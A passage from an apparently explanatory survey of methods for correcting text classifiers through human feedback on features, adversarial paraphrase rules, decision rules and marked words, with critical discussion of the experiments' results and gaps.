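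The researchers say the gains were small because most of the features were already relevant, so the original networks usually reached the right answer on new text. This fits the results on the two tasks. Disabling features helped a lot on the task where the networks had learned a strong shortcut that failed on the new text, but only a little on the other.

### What the experiments did not compare

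Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe no control in which they disabled random features. The first experiment partly makes up for this by comparing equal numbers of high-ranked and low-ranked features, and the surgeon-nurse task allows a rougher comparison between two sets of similar size. The newsgroup task has no such comparison. Disabling almost half the features makes a network simpler, and a simpler network might transfer better regardless of which features it loses. The posters' names make the researchers' explanation plausible, but disabling 14 random features would have tested it.

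The corrected networks also received extra training when the researchers refitted their classification parts, and the paper describes no original network that received the same. This confounds comparisons with the original, including the gain of 0.011 on Yelp, but not comparisons between different sets of disabled features, since all of those networks were refitted. Extra training alone is unlikely to have caused the fairer results on biographies, given what Hill and colleagues found about refitting on unbalanced data, though they tested other models and used a different measure.

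A third gap is that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not test FIND against any rival method. They mention several, including deleting irrelevant words from the training texts and adding copies of the texts with the genders swapped. Ribeiro and colleagues got results on the religion web pages by deleting words, but these cannot be compared with FIND's because they used a different type of classifier and reported accuracy instead of macro F1. A developer therefore cannot learn from the experiments whether to ask people about features or about words.

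The experiments also don't show whether labelling more data would have been a better use of people's time. Ten workers judging 30 word clouds give 300 answers for each network. If they had labelled 300 more reviews instead, the training set in the Amazon task would have quadrupled.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that data and architecture can matter more than disabling features. The best convolutional network trained on 500 Yelp reviews had its ten worst features disabled and scored 0.743. An uncorrected recurrent network trained on the same reviews scored 0.799. An uncorrected convolutional network trained on 3,000 clothing reviews, and no restaurant reviews, scored 0.789 on Yelp. Correcting features is easier to justify when more data would contain the same fault, as more biographies from the web probably would.

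Each task also had only three runs, so little can be concluded from differences of one or two hundredths. The large changes, such as the narrower gaps on biographies and the gain on the religion web pages, are still convincing.

### Beyond small convolutional networks

The networks in these experiments were simple even for 2020. Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes the framework as a way to debug "simple deep text classifiers". The code that Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni released supports only convolutional networks, though its page lists support for recurrent networks as planned and for some transformers, the model family that includes BERT, as possible.

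The amount of human work is one obstacle to using the method on transformers. With ten answers per feature, the 768 features of BERT-base would need 7,680 answers, compared with 300 for one of the small networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) instead, because there are fewer of them, but they did not test this.

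Another obstacle is finding a good way to display features. As with the recurrent networks, transformer features can draw on the whole text, which makes them hard to display. This is even harder in tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because a feature may respond to the relation between them. The researchers expected FIND to need changes to handle such tasks.

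Members of the same group used a different kind of explanation for sentence pairs. *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) uses influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training example affected a prediction. People give feedback on the influential examples instead of on word clouds, and the developers use this feedback to create additional training data that weaken the spurious correlation.

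## How do people correct a model by judging rules?

A word cloud shows a learned feature only indirectly, and it did so poorly for recurrent networks. Rules avoid this problem because people can read them directly. People judge two kinds of rule for different purposes. A failure rule describes a change to the input that makes a model go wrong, such as "replace 'movie' with 'film'". When people confirm that the change should not matter, the developers retrain the model to remove the fault. A decision rule is one that a classifier uses to reach its answer, such as "if the verb is 'notify', label the sentence as communication". It stays in the classifier if people accept it.

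### From paraphrases to failure rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, find failure rules by paraphrasing. Their method needs only the model's predictions, so it works without access to weights or features. A program takes a sentence x that the model labels correctly and generates paraphrases until the prediction changes. A paraphrase x′ is a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) if it meets two conditions:

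SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

Here f gives the model's prediction, and SemEq is 1 if the two sentences mean the same thing. The first prediction was correct and the meaning has not changed, so the new prediction must be a mistake.

The paraphrases come from translation systems that turn an English sentence into Portuguese and French and back again. P(x′|x) is the probability that this round trip turns x into x′. These probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases divides its probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

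S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

Suppose two sentences each have a paraphrase with probability 0.01, but the first sentence comes back unchanged with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.2. The first sentence's paraphrase then scores 0.5, and the second's scores 0.05. The program treats any score of at least 0.0008 as "same meaning". The researchers set this threshold using crowd workers' judgments.

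The program then generalises each edit into a rule. If "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the shortest rule is "What" → "Which". The program also proposes rules that include a neighbouring word ("What color" → "Which color") and rules that use grammatical classes in place of specific words ("What" + noun → "Which" + noun). The shortest rule is too broad, because it also produces "Which is he doing?". The rule with "color" applies to few questions. The rule that accepts any noun is a reasonable compromise.

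The program discards a rule unless at least 90% of the sentences it rewrites keep their meaning. From the remaining candidates it chooses a small set R that maximises this total:

Σ max S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x)), summed over every sentence x, with the maximum over the rules r in R

Here r(x) is the sentence after the rule changes it, and SEA is 1 if the change produces an adversary. Each sentence counts once, however many of the chosen rules flip its prediction. Suppose rule A flips sentences 1 to 4, rule B flips 1 to 3 and rule C flips 5 and 6, all with equal scores. If the program can choose two rules, it picks A and C, although B flips more sentences than C. Finding the best set is impractical for large collections, so the program repeatedly adds the rule that raises the total most. This shortcut guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total.

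Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on three models. One answers questions about a paragraph, one answers multiple-choice questions about an image, and one labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the share of correct predictions that become wrong under some of the rules.

| Task | Rule | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | "?" → "??" | 3% |
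| Questions about an image | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about an image | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | "movie" → "film" | 2% |
| Film reviews | "film" → "movie" | 1% |
| Film reviews | "is" → "was" | 4% |

These percentages can understate a fault. Nie (2019) points out in a reading group's blog post, *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, that they do not show how many sentences a rule applies to. If only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", the spelling rule would have broken every one of them.

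The faults also have different causes. The training questions about images began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", so the model was never trained on a question that began with "Which". The film-review rules point to something closer to a spurious correlation. In the published examples, changing "movie" to "film" turned negative predictions positive, and changing "film" to "movie" did the opposite. The classifier had apparently learned that "film" is slightly positive and "movie" slightly negative.

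### Experts as judges of generated rules

To compare generated rules with handmade ones, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. The experts first wrote replacement rules for the image questions and the film reviews. An interface immediately showed them how many mistakes each rule caused, and they kept their ten best. They then judged 20 generated rules per task and accepted only those that preserved the meaning. To keep the comparison fair, at most ten accepted rules counted.

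The rules the experts wrote themselves flipped 3.0% of the correct predictions on image questions and 3.3% on film reviews, while the generated rules they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Judging rules took 10.1 minutes for the image questions and 5.4 minutes for the reviews, compared with 16.9 and 12.9 minutes for writing them.

The experts were still necessary, since on average they accepted 17.32 of the 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.69 of the 20 for questions about images. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which improved "What is on the background?" but also turned "What is on?" into the meaningless "What is in?". Ribeiro and colleagues found that their meaning score penalises preposition changes too little and favours common words.

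Dividing the work between program and people also gave the best results in a separate test on single sentences. Crowd workers had ten attempts to paraphrase an image question so that the model's answer changed. They produced a valid adversary in 101 of 300 trials, and the program's top suggestion was valid in 108. When workers instead chose from the program's five best suggestions, the number rose to 135. For film reviews, the numbers were 76, 78 and 99.

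### Retraining on the rewritten text

To repair the models, Ribeiro and colleagues used the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for questions about images and 16 for film reviews. They applied these rules to the training data, added the rewritten examples with their original labels, and retrained the models on the enlarged set. The experts judged whole rules, whereas some other data augmentation methods use feedback on individual words.

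An invented example shows why this can remove a spurious correlation. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "film", 70 of them positive, and another 100 contain "movie", 40 of them positive, so the choice of word is correlated with the label. Applying both rules adds a "movie" copy of every "film" review and a "film" copy of every "movie" review. Each word now occurs in 200 reviews, 110 of them positive, so the choice of word no longer predicts the label. With only the rule "movie" → "film", 55% of "film" reviews and 40% of "movie" reviews would be positive, which is half the original gap.

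Ribeiro and colleagues measured the repair with a sensitivity test. They applied the accepted rules to validation examples that the model had labelled correctly and calculated the percentage of answers that changed. A model without the faults would score 0%.

| Task | Model | Validation error | Sensitivity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions | Original | 44.4% | 12.6% |
| Image questions | Retrained | 45.7% | 1.4% |
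| Film reviews | Original | 22.1% | 12.6% |
| Film reviews | Retrained | 21.3% | 3.4% |

The sensitivity errors fell sharply, and validation error changed no more than it did from retraining with a different random start. The film-review classifier learned from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and its error did not rise on validation sentences from IMDB. This result is slightly more informative than an ordinary validation score because the validation sentences came from a different source.

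However, the sensitivity test applied the same rules as the retraining, though to new sentences. The result shows that a model can learn to ignore the difference between "movie" and "film" after seeing many pairs of reviews that differ only in that word. It does not show that the model became less sensitive to other harmless changes of wording. Ribeiro and colleagues could have tested whether it did by retraining on half the rules and measuring errors on the other half.

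The selection of the rules probably exaggerates the improvement too, because the program chose rules that flipped the original model's predictions on those validation sentences. Some of the flips must have been close calls, which a new model would get right or wrong for different reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues report no sensitivity error for a model retrained on the unchanged data, so we don't know how much of the drop came from retraining alone. Retraining alone can't explain the whole drop, because a model retrained only on American spelling would not learn what "colour" means.

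### Same meaning or same label

The experts judged whether a rule preserved meaning, but retraining depends on whether it preserves the correct label. Changing "Ray Charles is legendary" to "Ray Charles was legendary" changes the meaning a little, but both sentences are equally positive. Nie similarly points out that two sentences can be interchangeable for a particular task without being synonyms, and that linguists have no precise definition of "same meaning".

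The difference matters when the spurious signal has a meaning of its own. Suppose a surgeon-or-nurse classifier relies on "she". The rule "she" → "he" would expose the fault, but it changes what the biography says about its subject, so an expert who follows the instructions would reject it. The expert would probably never see the rule anyway, because a good translation system keeps the gender of a pronoun. For this task, it would be better to ask the expert whether the edit could change the person's occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues' use of replacement rules can find faults of wording, but it misses most faults that concern gender, religion or the names of newsgroup authors.

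Bad rules can also do damage in retraining. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied two programs that swap words for synonyms until a model's prediction changes. They did not test Ribeiro and colleagues' rules. People rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the two programs averaged only 2.70 and 3.28. In one case, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

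Morris and colleagues then tightened one program's limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgments. The original program had changed the prediction for over 80% of the inputs, but the stricter version did so for fewer than 20%. Training on the original program's examples lowered a model's accuracy, while training on the stricter version's examples did not. This supports having people check rules before developers use them as training data. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking people only whether two sentences are "similar", because they may say yes when the sentences differ by one important word.

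### Rules that make the decision

In HEIDL, people judge decision rules for classifying sentences in legal contracts. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) built the system at IBM and the University of Michigan. In their study, the task was to find sentences about communication between the parties, such as "Notices may be transmitted electronically".

A language-processing program first works out who does what to whom in each sentence. Conditions then test the results, for example whether the verb is in the passive or whether it appears in a dictionary of verbs like "notify" and "transmit". A neural learner combines these conditions into rules and gives each rule a weight:

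w: communication(x) ← condition₁(x) and condition₂(x) and …

A sentence that meets all of a rule's conditions receives the rule's weight, and a higher weight makes the label more likely. The learner produced 188 rules from 183 different conditions.

People then review the rules in an interface that lists each one's precision, recall and F1 on the training data. They can sort and filter the list, and each rule comes with up to four sentences it labels correctly and four it labels wrongly. As they approve or reject rules, the interface updates the combined score of all approved rules. It can also show how much a further rule would add, which is useful when a rule looks good but covers the same sentences as earlier rules. They can also edit rules. If they drop a condition, the rule applies to more sentences, and the interface shows examples of the new ones.

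The approved rules, without their weights, replace the original model. The new classifier labels a sentence as communication if any approved rule applies. No network is retrained, so no hidden part could relearn a rejected pattern.

### Did expert selection improve the contract classifier?

Four IBM data scientists used HEIDL for about 30 minutes each. The training data was 28,174 sentences from 149 of IBM's procurement contracts. Each data scientist ended up with five to eight rules. Yang and colleagues tested the rules on 1,259 sentences from 11 contracts of other firms, which the data scientists had not seen. They afterwards combined the rules of two, three or all four people and averaged the results over the possible teams.

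| Classifier | F1 on other firms' contracts |
|---|---|
| All 188 weighted rules | 0.67 |
| Approved rules of all four data scientists | 0.55 |
| Approved rules of three, average | 0.52 |
| Approved rules of two, average | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network | 0.44 |
| Top rules, chosen automatically | 0.41 |
| Approved rules of one, average | 0.32 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that HEIDL improves generalisation and that the experts did better than supervised learning alone. The table supports only part of this. The combined rules beat the recurrent network and the automatic choice of top rules. But the full weighted set, which also came from supervised learning alone, scored 0.12 higher than the experts' rules. Human selection made the classifier much shorter and easier to read, but less accurate on the new contracts.

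The comparison with the recurrent network gives little evidence about human judgment. The network received only the words of each sentence, whereas the rules also used handmade dictionaries and an analysis of the sentence's structure. The full weighted set of rules beat the network by 0.23 before anyone had looked at them, so the advantage came from the conditions and the learner.

The automatic choice of top rules is a fairer comparison, because it also produced a short, unweighted list. Four people together beat it by 0.14, but one person scored 0.09 below it on average. Yang and colleagues mention that one participant "subsumed the others in all combinations". If this means that the participant's rules alone scored 0.55, the other three people averaged about 0.24 individually. The published averages and standard deviations for teams of two and three fit this reading closely. In that case,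 larger teams did better mainly because they were more likely to include this person, and the other three data scientists together scored about 0.43, close to the recurrent network's score.

The full set may have done better because a weighted classifier can treat a rule as weak evidence, while an approved rule assigns the label by itself. Experts therefore have to reject rules that are informative but not reliable enough to stand alone. Developers could instead remove only the rules that experts consider irrelevant and refit the weights of the rest, as FIND does with features. Yang and colleagues do not report testing this, although it would have separated the effect of human judgment from the effect of dropping the weights.

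The study covered one label and four people, so the exact scores matter less than their order. Its main finding is that a set of rules that experts approve can generalise worse than the set they chose from.

Prithviraj Sen, one of HEIDL's developers, continued to work on neural rule learning in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2021). Some neural rule learners use fixed approximations of "and" and "or", which limits how well they fit the data. Others are only loosely based on logic, so the "rules" they produce are hard to interpret. The paper uses logical neural networks, which have adjustable parameters but stay close to ordinary true-or-false logic. That closeness matters for human feedback, since approving a rule means little if the network computes something else.

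### Other ways to produce decision rules

HEIDL's learner needed thousands of labelled sentences. *Unsupervised Expressive Rules Provide Explainability and Assist Human Experts Grasping New Domains* (Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues, 2020) presents GrASP-lite, a method that generates rules without any labels. It compares a new collection of texts with a background collection and looks for patterns that are more common in the new one. One pattern, a word for a rank followed closely by a word for communication, matches both "first let us address" and "our second argument". An expert could then pick out the patterns that fit the category of interest, or edit them.

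Shnarch and colleagues tested the method on 26 categories from ten data sets, using a program in place of the human expert. For each category, the program used a small labelled sample to select the most informative rules. At least one version of the method ranked first in 14 categories. On spam text messages, for example, the better version reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.50 for a clustering method. The results show that the lists contain useful rules, but they don't show whether people would find them. Shnarch and colleagues expect a human expert to do better than the program. However, the average data scientist in the HEIDL study did worse than an automatic selection, though the task and the selection method were different.

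People can also write the rules themselves with statistical help. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues, 2021) presents CASE, a tool that lists the words most typical of a class. The user combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and the tool immediately scores each rule. Westermann and colleagues wrote rules for four legal data sets and compared them with rules learned by a program and with a support vector machine. All three methods used the same small training sets. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes, except for the trade-secrets data, where it gives the score for the single class.

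| Data set | Rules written with CASE | Automatically learned rules | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' claims | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Sections of court decisions | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Trade secrets | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Statutory interpretation | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The handwritten rules had higher precision than the learned rules on all four data sets, but they missed more examples. They also made far more sense. To find the analysis section of a court decision, Westermann and colleagues looked for "cannot", "apparent", "prohibit" or "definition". The learned rules for the same class included conditions such as the absence of "february 17", which surely has nothing to do with legal analysis.

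Human feedback should remove accidental conditions like this one. But the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, where such conditions may still help. An out-of-distribution test might have favoured the handwritten rules. It would also have been useful to let people edit the learned rules instead of starting from a list of words.

### Edited rules as overlays and as training data

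HEIDL replaces the original model with a short list of rules, which is a serious drawback if the model is much more accurate than any such list. Two other methods keep the model and let people edit rules that approximate its behaviour. Both were developed for tables of data, such as loan applications, not for text.

Daly and colleagues (2021) proposed Overlay, a layer that applies edited rules to a model's predictions without changing the model. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes Overlay as storing the difference between the original rule and the edited one. Suppose the model approves loans from age 30 and an expert lowers the minimum to 25. When a 27-year-old applies, the "soft" version of the layer changes the age to one that satisfies the old rule, runs the model on the changed application, and returns its prediction. The "hard" version returns the answer that the edited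 rule requires.

An overlay, which Daly and colleagues call a "patch", takes effect immediately, without retraining. But Alkan and colleagues expect a system with many patches to become hard to maintain. An overlay also works poorly when an edited rule differs greatly from what the model has learned.

Alkan and colleagues turn the edited rules into training data instead. Their method, FROTE, starts by relabelling or removing training examples that contradict the rules, if the user allows it. It then creates new examples between existing ones. For a numerical column, it takes an example x, picks a similar example x′ that satisfies the same rule, and computes:

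new value = x + u(x′ − x), with u a random number between 0 and 1

If the two applicants are 24 and 28 years old and u is 0.25, the new applicant is 25. The label comes from the edited rule, not from either neighbour. If too few examples satisfy a rule, the program temporarily drops some of the rule's conditions to find neighbours, but the new example must still satisfy the full rule.

FROTE adds these examples in batches and retrains the model after each batch. It keeps a batch only if a combined score improves. Half of the score is the model's agreement with the rules where they apply, and the other half is its F1 on the remaining data, so that a correction does not make the model much worse on that data.

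On eight data sets, adding examples gave better results than relabelling alone for all three types of classifier. The benefit was largest when the training data contained no examples that the rules covered. In a comparison on two medical and biological data sets, FROTE raised the combined score by 0.009 to 0.041. The soft overlay changed it by −0.017 to 0.006, and the hard overlay lowered it by 0.150 to 0.237. The hard overlay's result is puzzling, because a layer that always returns the rule's answer should agree with the rule perfectly, and it leaves all other predictions unchanged. Alkan and colleagues attribute the result to rules that differed too much from the original model, but this does not explain how full agreement could lower the score.

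No real users took part in these experiments. The researchers randomly altered rules that described the original model, for example by reversing a condition, and measured success by agreement with the altered rules. The same rules shaped both the training data and the test, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' sensitivity test. The experiments show that retraining can make a model follow new rules, but not that following them makes it more accurate.

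FROTE's method of creating examples does not work for text, because there is no sentence a quarter of the way between two others. Alkan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be limited to tables. For text, the rule itself has to produce or select the examples. Ribeiro and colleagues' replacement rules produce them by editing sentences. *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (2019) describes a way to select them. People explain in ordinary language why a text has a certain label, a program converts each explanation into a logical rule, and the rules label a large collection of unlabelled texts for training. Neural modules relax the rules' conditions so that texts that almost match can also be used. The method aims to build a classifier from very few labels, but a developer could use the same kind of rule to add examples that counter a known fault.

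The idea behind Overlay is easier to transfer. A developer could change "colour" to "color" in every question before it reaches the model, which guarantees the same answer for both spellings without retraining. Replacing "movie" with "film" everywhere would likewise keep the choice of word from affecting a review's label. But the classifier would still treat "film" as slightly positive, and would now apply that bias to every review that mentions a movie.

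## How does correcting a model by marking words work?

People usually give word-level feedback on individual texts instead of rules or word clouds. Developers can delete the words people mark as irrelevant, add altered copies of the texts to the training data, or penalise the model during training for relying on those words.

### Early systems with editable words

The early systems in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used naive Bayes classifiers, which are easy to explain and edit. Stumpf and colleagues (2009) let people mark words in a classifier that sorted email. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) let people adjust the word weights in a classifier that sorted texts by topic.

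A naive Bayes classifier compares how common each word is in the two classes:

odds of "work" = prior odds × Π P(word | work) / P(word | private), multiplied over all words in the email

If "Tuesday" makes up 0.3% of the words in work emails and 0.1% in private ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds of "work" by three. A user who considers the word irrelevant can set this factor to one. This removes the word's influence completely, as the user intended, because the model consists only of these factors and the prior odds.

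Neural networks and many support vector machines have no fixed factor for each word, so developers have to estimate how much a word contributed to a prediction. People's corrections can only be as good as those estimates.

### Deleting the rejected words

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated word contributions with LIME, a method that makes thousands of copies of a text with random words missing and records the classifier's prediction for each copy. LIME then fits a weighted sum that approximates those predictions from the words present, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The sum may use only a few words, and their weights are the attribution scores.

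The researchers showed crowd workers ten newsgroup posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and asked which words to remove. They chose posts that together covered as many important words as possible without repetition. Ten workers each marked words for the original classifier, which was retrained without them to produce ten new classifiers. Five new workers then did the same for each of those, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. The workers had no expertise in machine learning and did not know that the researchers would test the classifiers on web pages about religion.

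The workers started from the support vector machine that had scored 57.3% on those pages. Ribeiro and colleagues give the accuracies for the crowd's three rounds only in a chart, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that the model generalised better after every round. Each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work, which removed about 200 words. Of those words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers. When the researchers picked the posts at random, workers removed only 157 words, and the classifiers improved less. Ribeiro and colleagues describe no control that deleted 200 words at random, but the workers' agreement suggests that the choice of words mattered.

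Deleting a word from all training and test texts guarantees that two texts that differ only in that word get the same prediction. But the classifier can still use a synonym or a proxy, as happened when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted gendered words.

Deleting a word also removes it where it is relevant. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, measured this effect on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Their classifiers tended to flag any text containing group words such as "Muslim" or "black". They also tested on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained such words and that they assumed to be free of hate speech. Removing 25 group words raised a simple word-based classifier's accuracy on the articles from 75.6% to 89.7%, but lowered its F1 on Gab posts from 59.6% to 53.4%. A classifier may need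 a group's name to recognise that an insult is aimed at the group.

### Adding copies with the word changed

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned people's marks into training examples. Their method, CAIPI, repeatedly picks an unlabelled text that should be informative, such as one the model is unsure about. It shows a person the model's prediction and the words behind it, as estimated by LIME. (The name is a joke, since caipirinhas are made with limes.)

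If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label and the words are both right, no correction is needed. If the label is right but the words are wrong, the person marks the irrelevant words. For each marked word, CAIPI adds a fixed number of copies of the text, with the word changed and the label kept, and retrains the model.

Suppose the text is "Keith doubts that God exists", its label is "atheism", and the person marks "Keith". CAIPI could add the copy "Anna doubts that God exists", also labelled "atheism". An invented classifier that adds up the weights of the names and "doubts" and ignores the other words shows the effect. Training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give each text a total of at least 1, much as a support vector machine does.

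With only the original text, "Keith" and "doubts" each get a weight of 0.5. With the copy, the two names get 0.33 each and "doubts" gets 0.67. In general, c copies with c different names give these weights:

each name: 1 / (c + 2)

"doubts": (c + 1) / (c + 2)

Five copies, each with a different name, reduce the weight of "Keith" to 0.14. Using "Anna" in all five would leave it at 0.33 and make "Anna" an equally strong sign of atheism. A copy without any name would reduce it to zero, because the weight of "doubts" alone would have to equal 1.

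In a real data set, however, "Keith" still occurs only in atheism posts, because CAIPI's copies never put the name into posts about Christianity. A model whose training loss falls as its predictions become more confident, such as logistic regression, can therefore keep some weight on the name. The rules that swapped "movie" and "film" in both directions avoided this problem.

The effect of corrections also depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on small coloured images that two rules classified equally well, and corrected the model towards one of the rules. A support vector machine that favours a few non-zero weights moved clearly towards the chosen rule, while one that spreads its weight over many inputs hardly changed.

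In another test of CAIPI, on newsgroup posts, a simulated person correctly marked every irrelevant word. The corrected model's explanations contained more of the relevant words than an uncorrected model's. But a statistical procedure had picked about a fifth of all words as relevant. These may have included spurious words such as posters' names, which can be very informative in this data set.

Counterexamples teach the model to ignore a word in the texts that people have corrected, but it may still use the word in other texts. Other posters' names still influence the model as much as before unless someone marks those too. The explanations can also vary between runs because LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the text, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times on each prediction and kept the words it selected most often.

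### Penalising the model for using a word

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the texts unchanged and added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = Σ −yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd × ∂(Σ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙd)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual label error, in which pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for text n and yₙₖ marks the correct class. The second term is the penalty, in which xₙd reflects how often word d occurs in text n, and Aₙd is one if a person marked that word as irrelevant there and zero otherwise. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in xₙd would affect the sum of the log probabilities over the classes. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and last terms.

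If nobody marks anything, the second term is zero and training proceeds as usual. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deletion because people's marks may be imprecise. They did not reward the model for using relevant words, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients for those words should be.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a word. Suppose a marked word adds 5 to the log-odds of "atheism" and nothing else in the text matters. The probability of "atheism" is then 0.993, and removing the word would lower it to 0.5. But the gradient of the probability is only 0.03, because the probability is already close to its maximum.

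The gradient of the summed log probabilities does not have this weakness. With two classes, it equals (1 − 2p) times the word's effect on the log-odds, or about −4.9 here, so the penalty is large. This may be why log probabilities worked better for Ross and colleagues. But this gradient is zero when p is 0.5. If other words subtract 5 from the log-odds, the marked word incurs no penalty in that text, although removing it would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.007. The word may still be penalized in other texts.

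On 20 Newsgroups, Ross and colleagues found that gradients and LIME picked out mostly the same words, including "edu" as a sign of atheism. They tested the penalty on images that two rules classified equally well. Marking the pixels behind one rule made the network use the other. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training step included some of them.

Teso and Kersting compared this penalty with counterexamples on pictures of clothes. Each picture had a small patch in a corner whose shade revealed the label in training but was random in the test. The uncorrected network scored 48%. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, the gradient penalty raised it to 85%, and adding several copies did slightly better than the penalty. The two methods therefore work about equally well when every mark is correct and the spurious signal is easy to randomise,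 but it is harder to replace a word in a sentence without affecting the rest.

### Penalties on identity words

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci used a penalty to stop a convolutional network from treating identity words as signs of toxicity. They scored words with integrated gradients, which give each word its share of the change in the model's output as the input moves from an uninformative text to the real one. In the example with log-odds of 5, the marked word would score 0.993 − 0.5 = 0.493, which is the full effect of removing it.

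The penalty is the squared difference between each listed word's score and a target, which is zero for identity words. The network learned from 95,692 comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Liu and Avci also tested it on sentences made from templates, such as "I am" or "I hate" followed by an identity word. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

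| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, template sentences | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Identity words replaced by one placeholder | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty from the start | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added to a trained network | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The placeholder makes sentences about different groups identical, so it guarantees zero on both bias measures. It also hides information the network needs, which lowers F1 by 0.121. The penalty brings bias very close to zero without that drop in F1. With the penalty, the network's toxicity score for "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as its new score for "I am straight".

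But template sentences are much simpler than real comments. On Wikipedia comments that contain identity words, F1 rose only from 0.692 to 0.697. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that their network may miss an identity word used as an insult, and that someone has to supply the list of words.

Kennedy and colleagues wanted the model to keep using group words in combination with other words. Their penalty for BERT is α Σ φ(w)², where φ(w) is the average change in the hate score when a program blanks out the group word w. The average covers many contexts, which the program creates by replacing the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model before it blanks out w.

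For example, suppose a group word adds 1.8 to the hate score in the one context in ten that is insulting, and subtracts 0.2 in the other nine. Its average effect is zero, so there is no penalty, but the word still helps the model recognise insults. A simpler version, plain occlusion, blanks out the word only in its original context, so it also penalises this useful combination of word and context. The table shows averages over ten runs.

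| Correction of BERT | F1, Gab posts | Recall, Gab posts | Accuracy, New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Group words removed | 63.4% | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| Many contexts, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Many contexts, α = 1 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty reduced false alarms on the news articles as much as removing the words did, and the model found 69% of the hateful posts, compared with 60% when the words were removed. This is good evidence that a penalty can preserve useful context. The weaker penalty scored higher on Gab posts but achieved only about half of the improvement on the articles, so developers have to choose between better scores on the posts and fewer false alarms on the articles.

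The effect was smaller for a model trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Its accuracy on news articles was already 92.3%, and the stronger penalty raised it to 95.4%.

A penalty guarantees less than deletion because training balances it against the label error. Even a score of zero means only that the word has no effect by the chosen measure. In the example with ten contexts, the word's remaining influence is deliberate, but the same average could hide a harmful influence. The penalty also applies only to listed words, so a model can start relying on an unlisted synonym instead.

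### Describing the correction in sentences

Some words matter only when they occur with another word, which a list of words cannot express. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) let people explain corrections in sentences instead. Their method, REMOTE, adapts a trained model to texts from a new source. A person sees a text with the influential words highlighted, gives the correct label, describes the faulty pattern, and says which scores should rise or fall.

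In one example, a model had labelled the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive. The annotator described the pattern as a negative word followed by "than" and a positive word, and asked for a higher attribution score for the negative word. As in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, a program turns such descriptions into logical rules and searches unlabelled texts for matches, so feedback about the words in one sentence also applies to new texts.

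People can also correct the interaction between two words, p and q:

interaction(p, q) = importance of p − importance of p when q is blanked out

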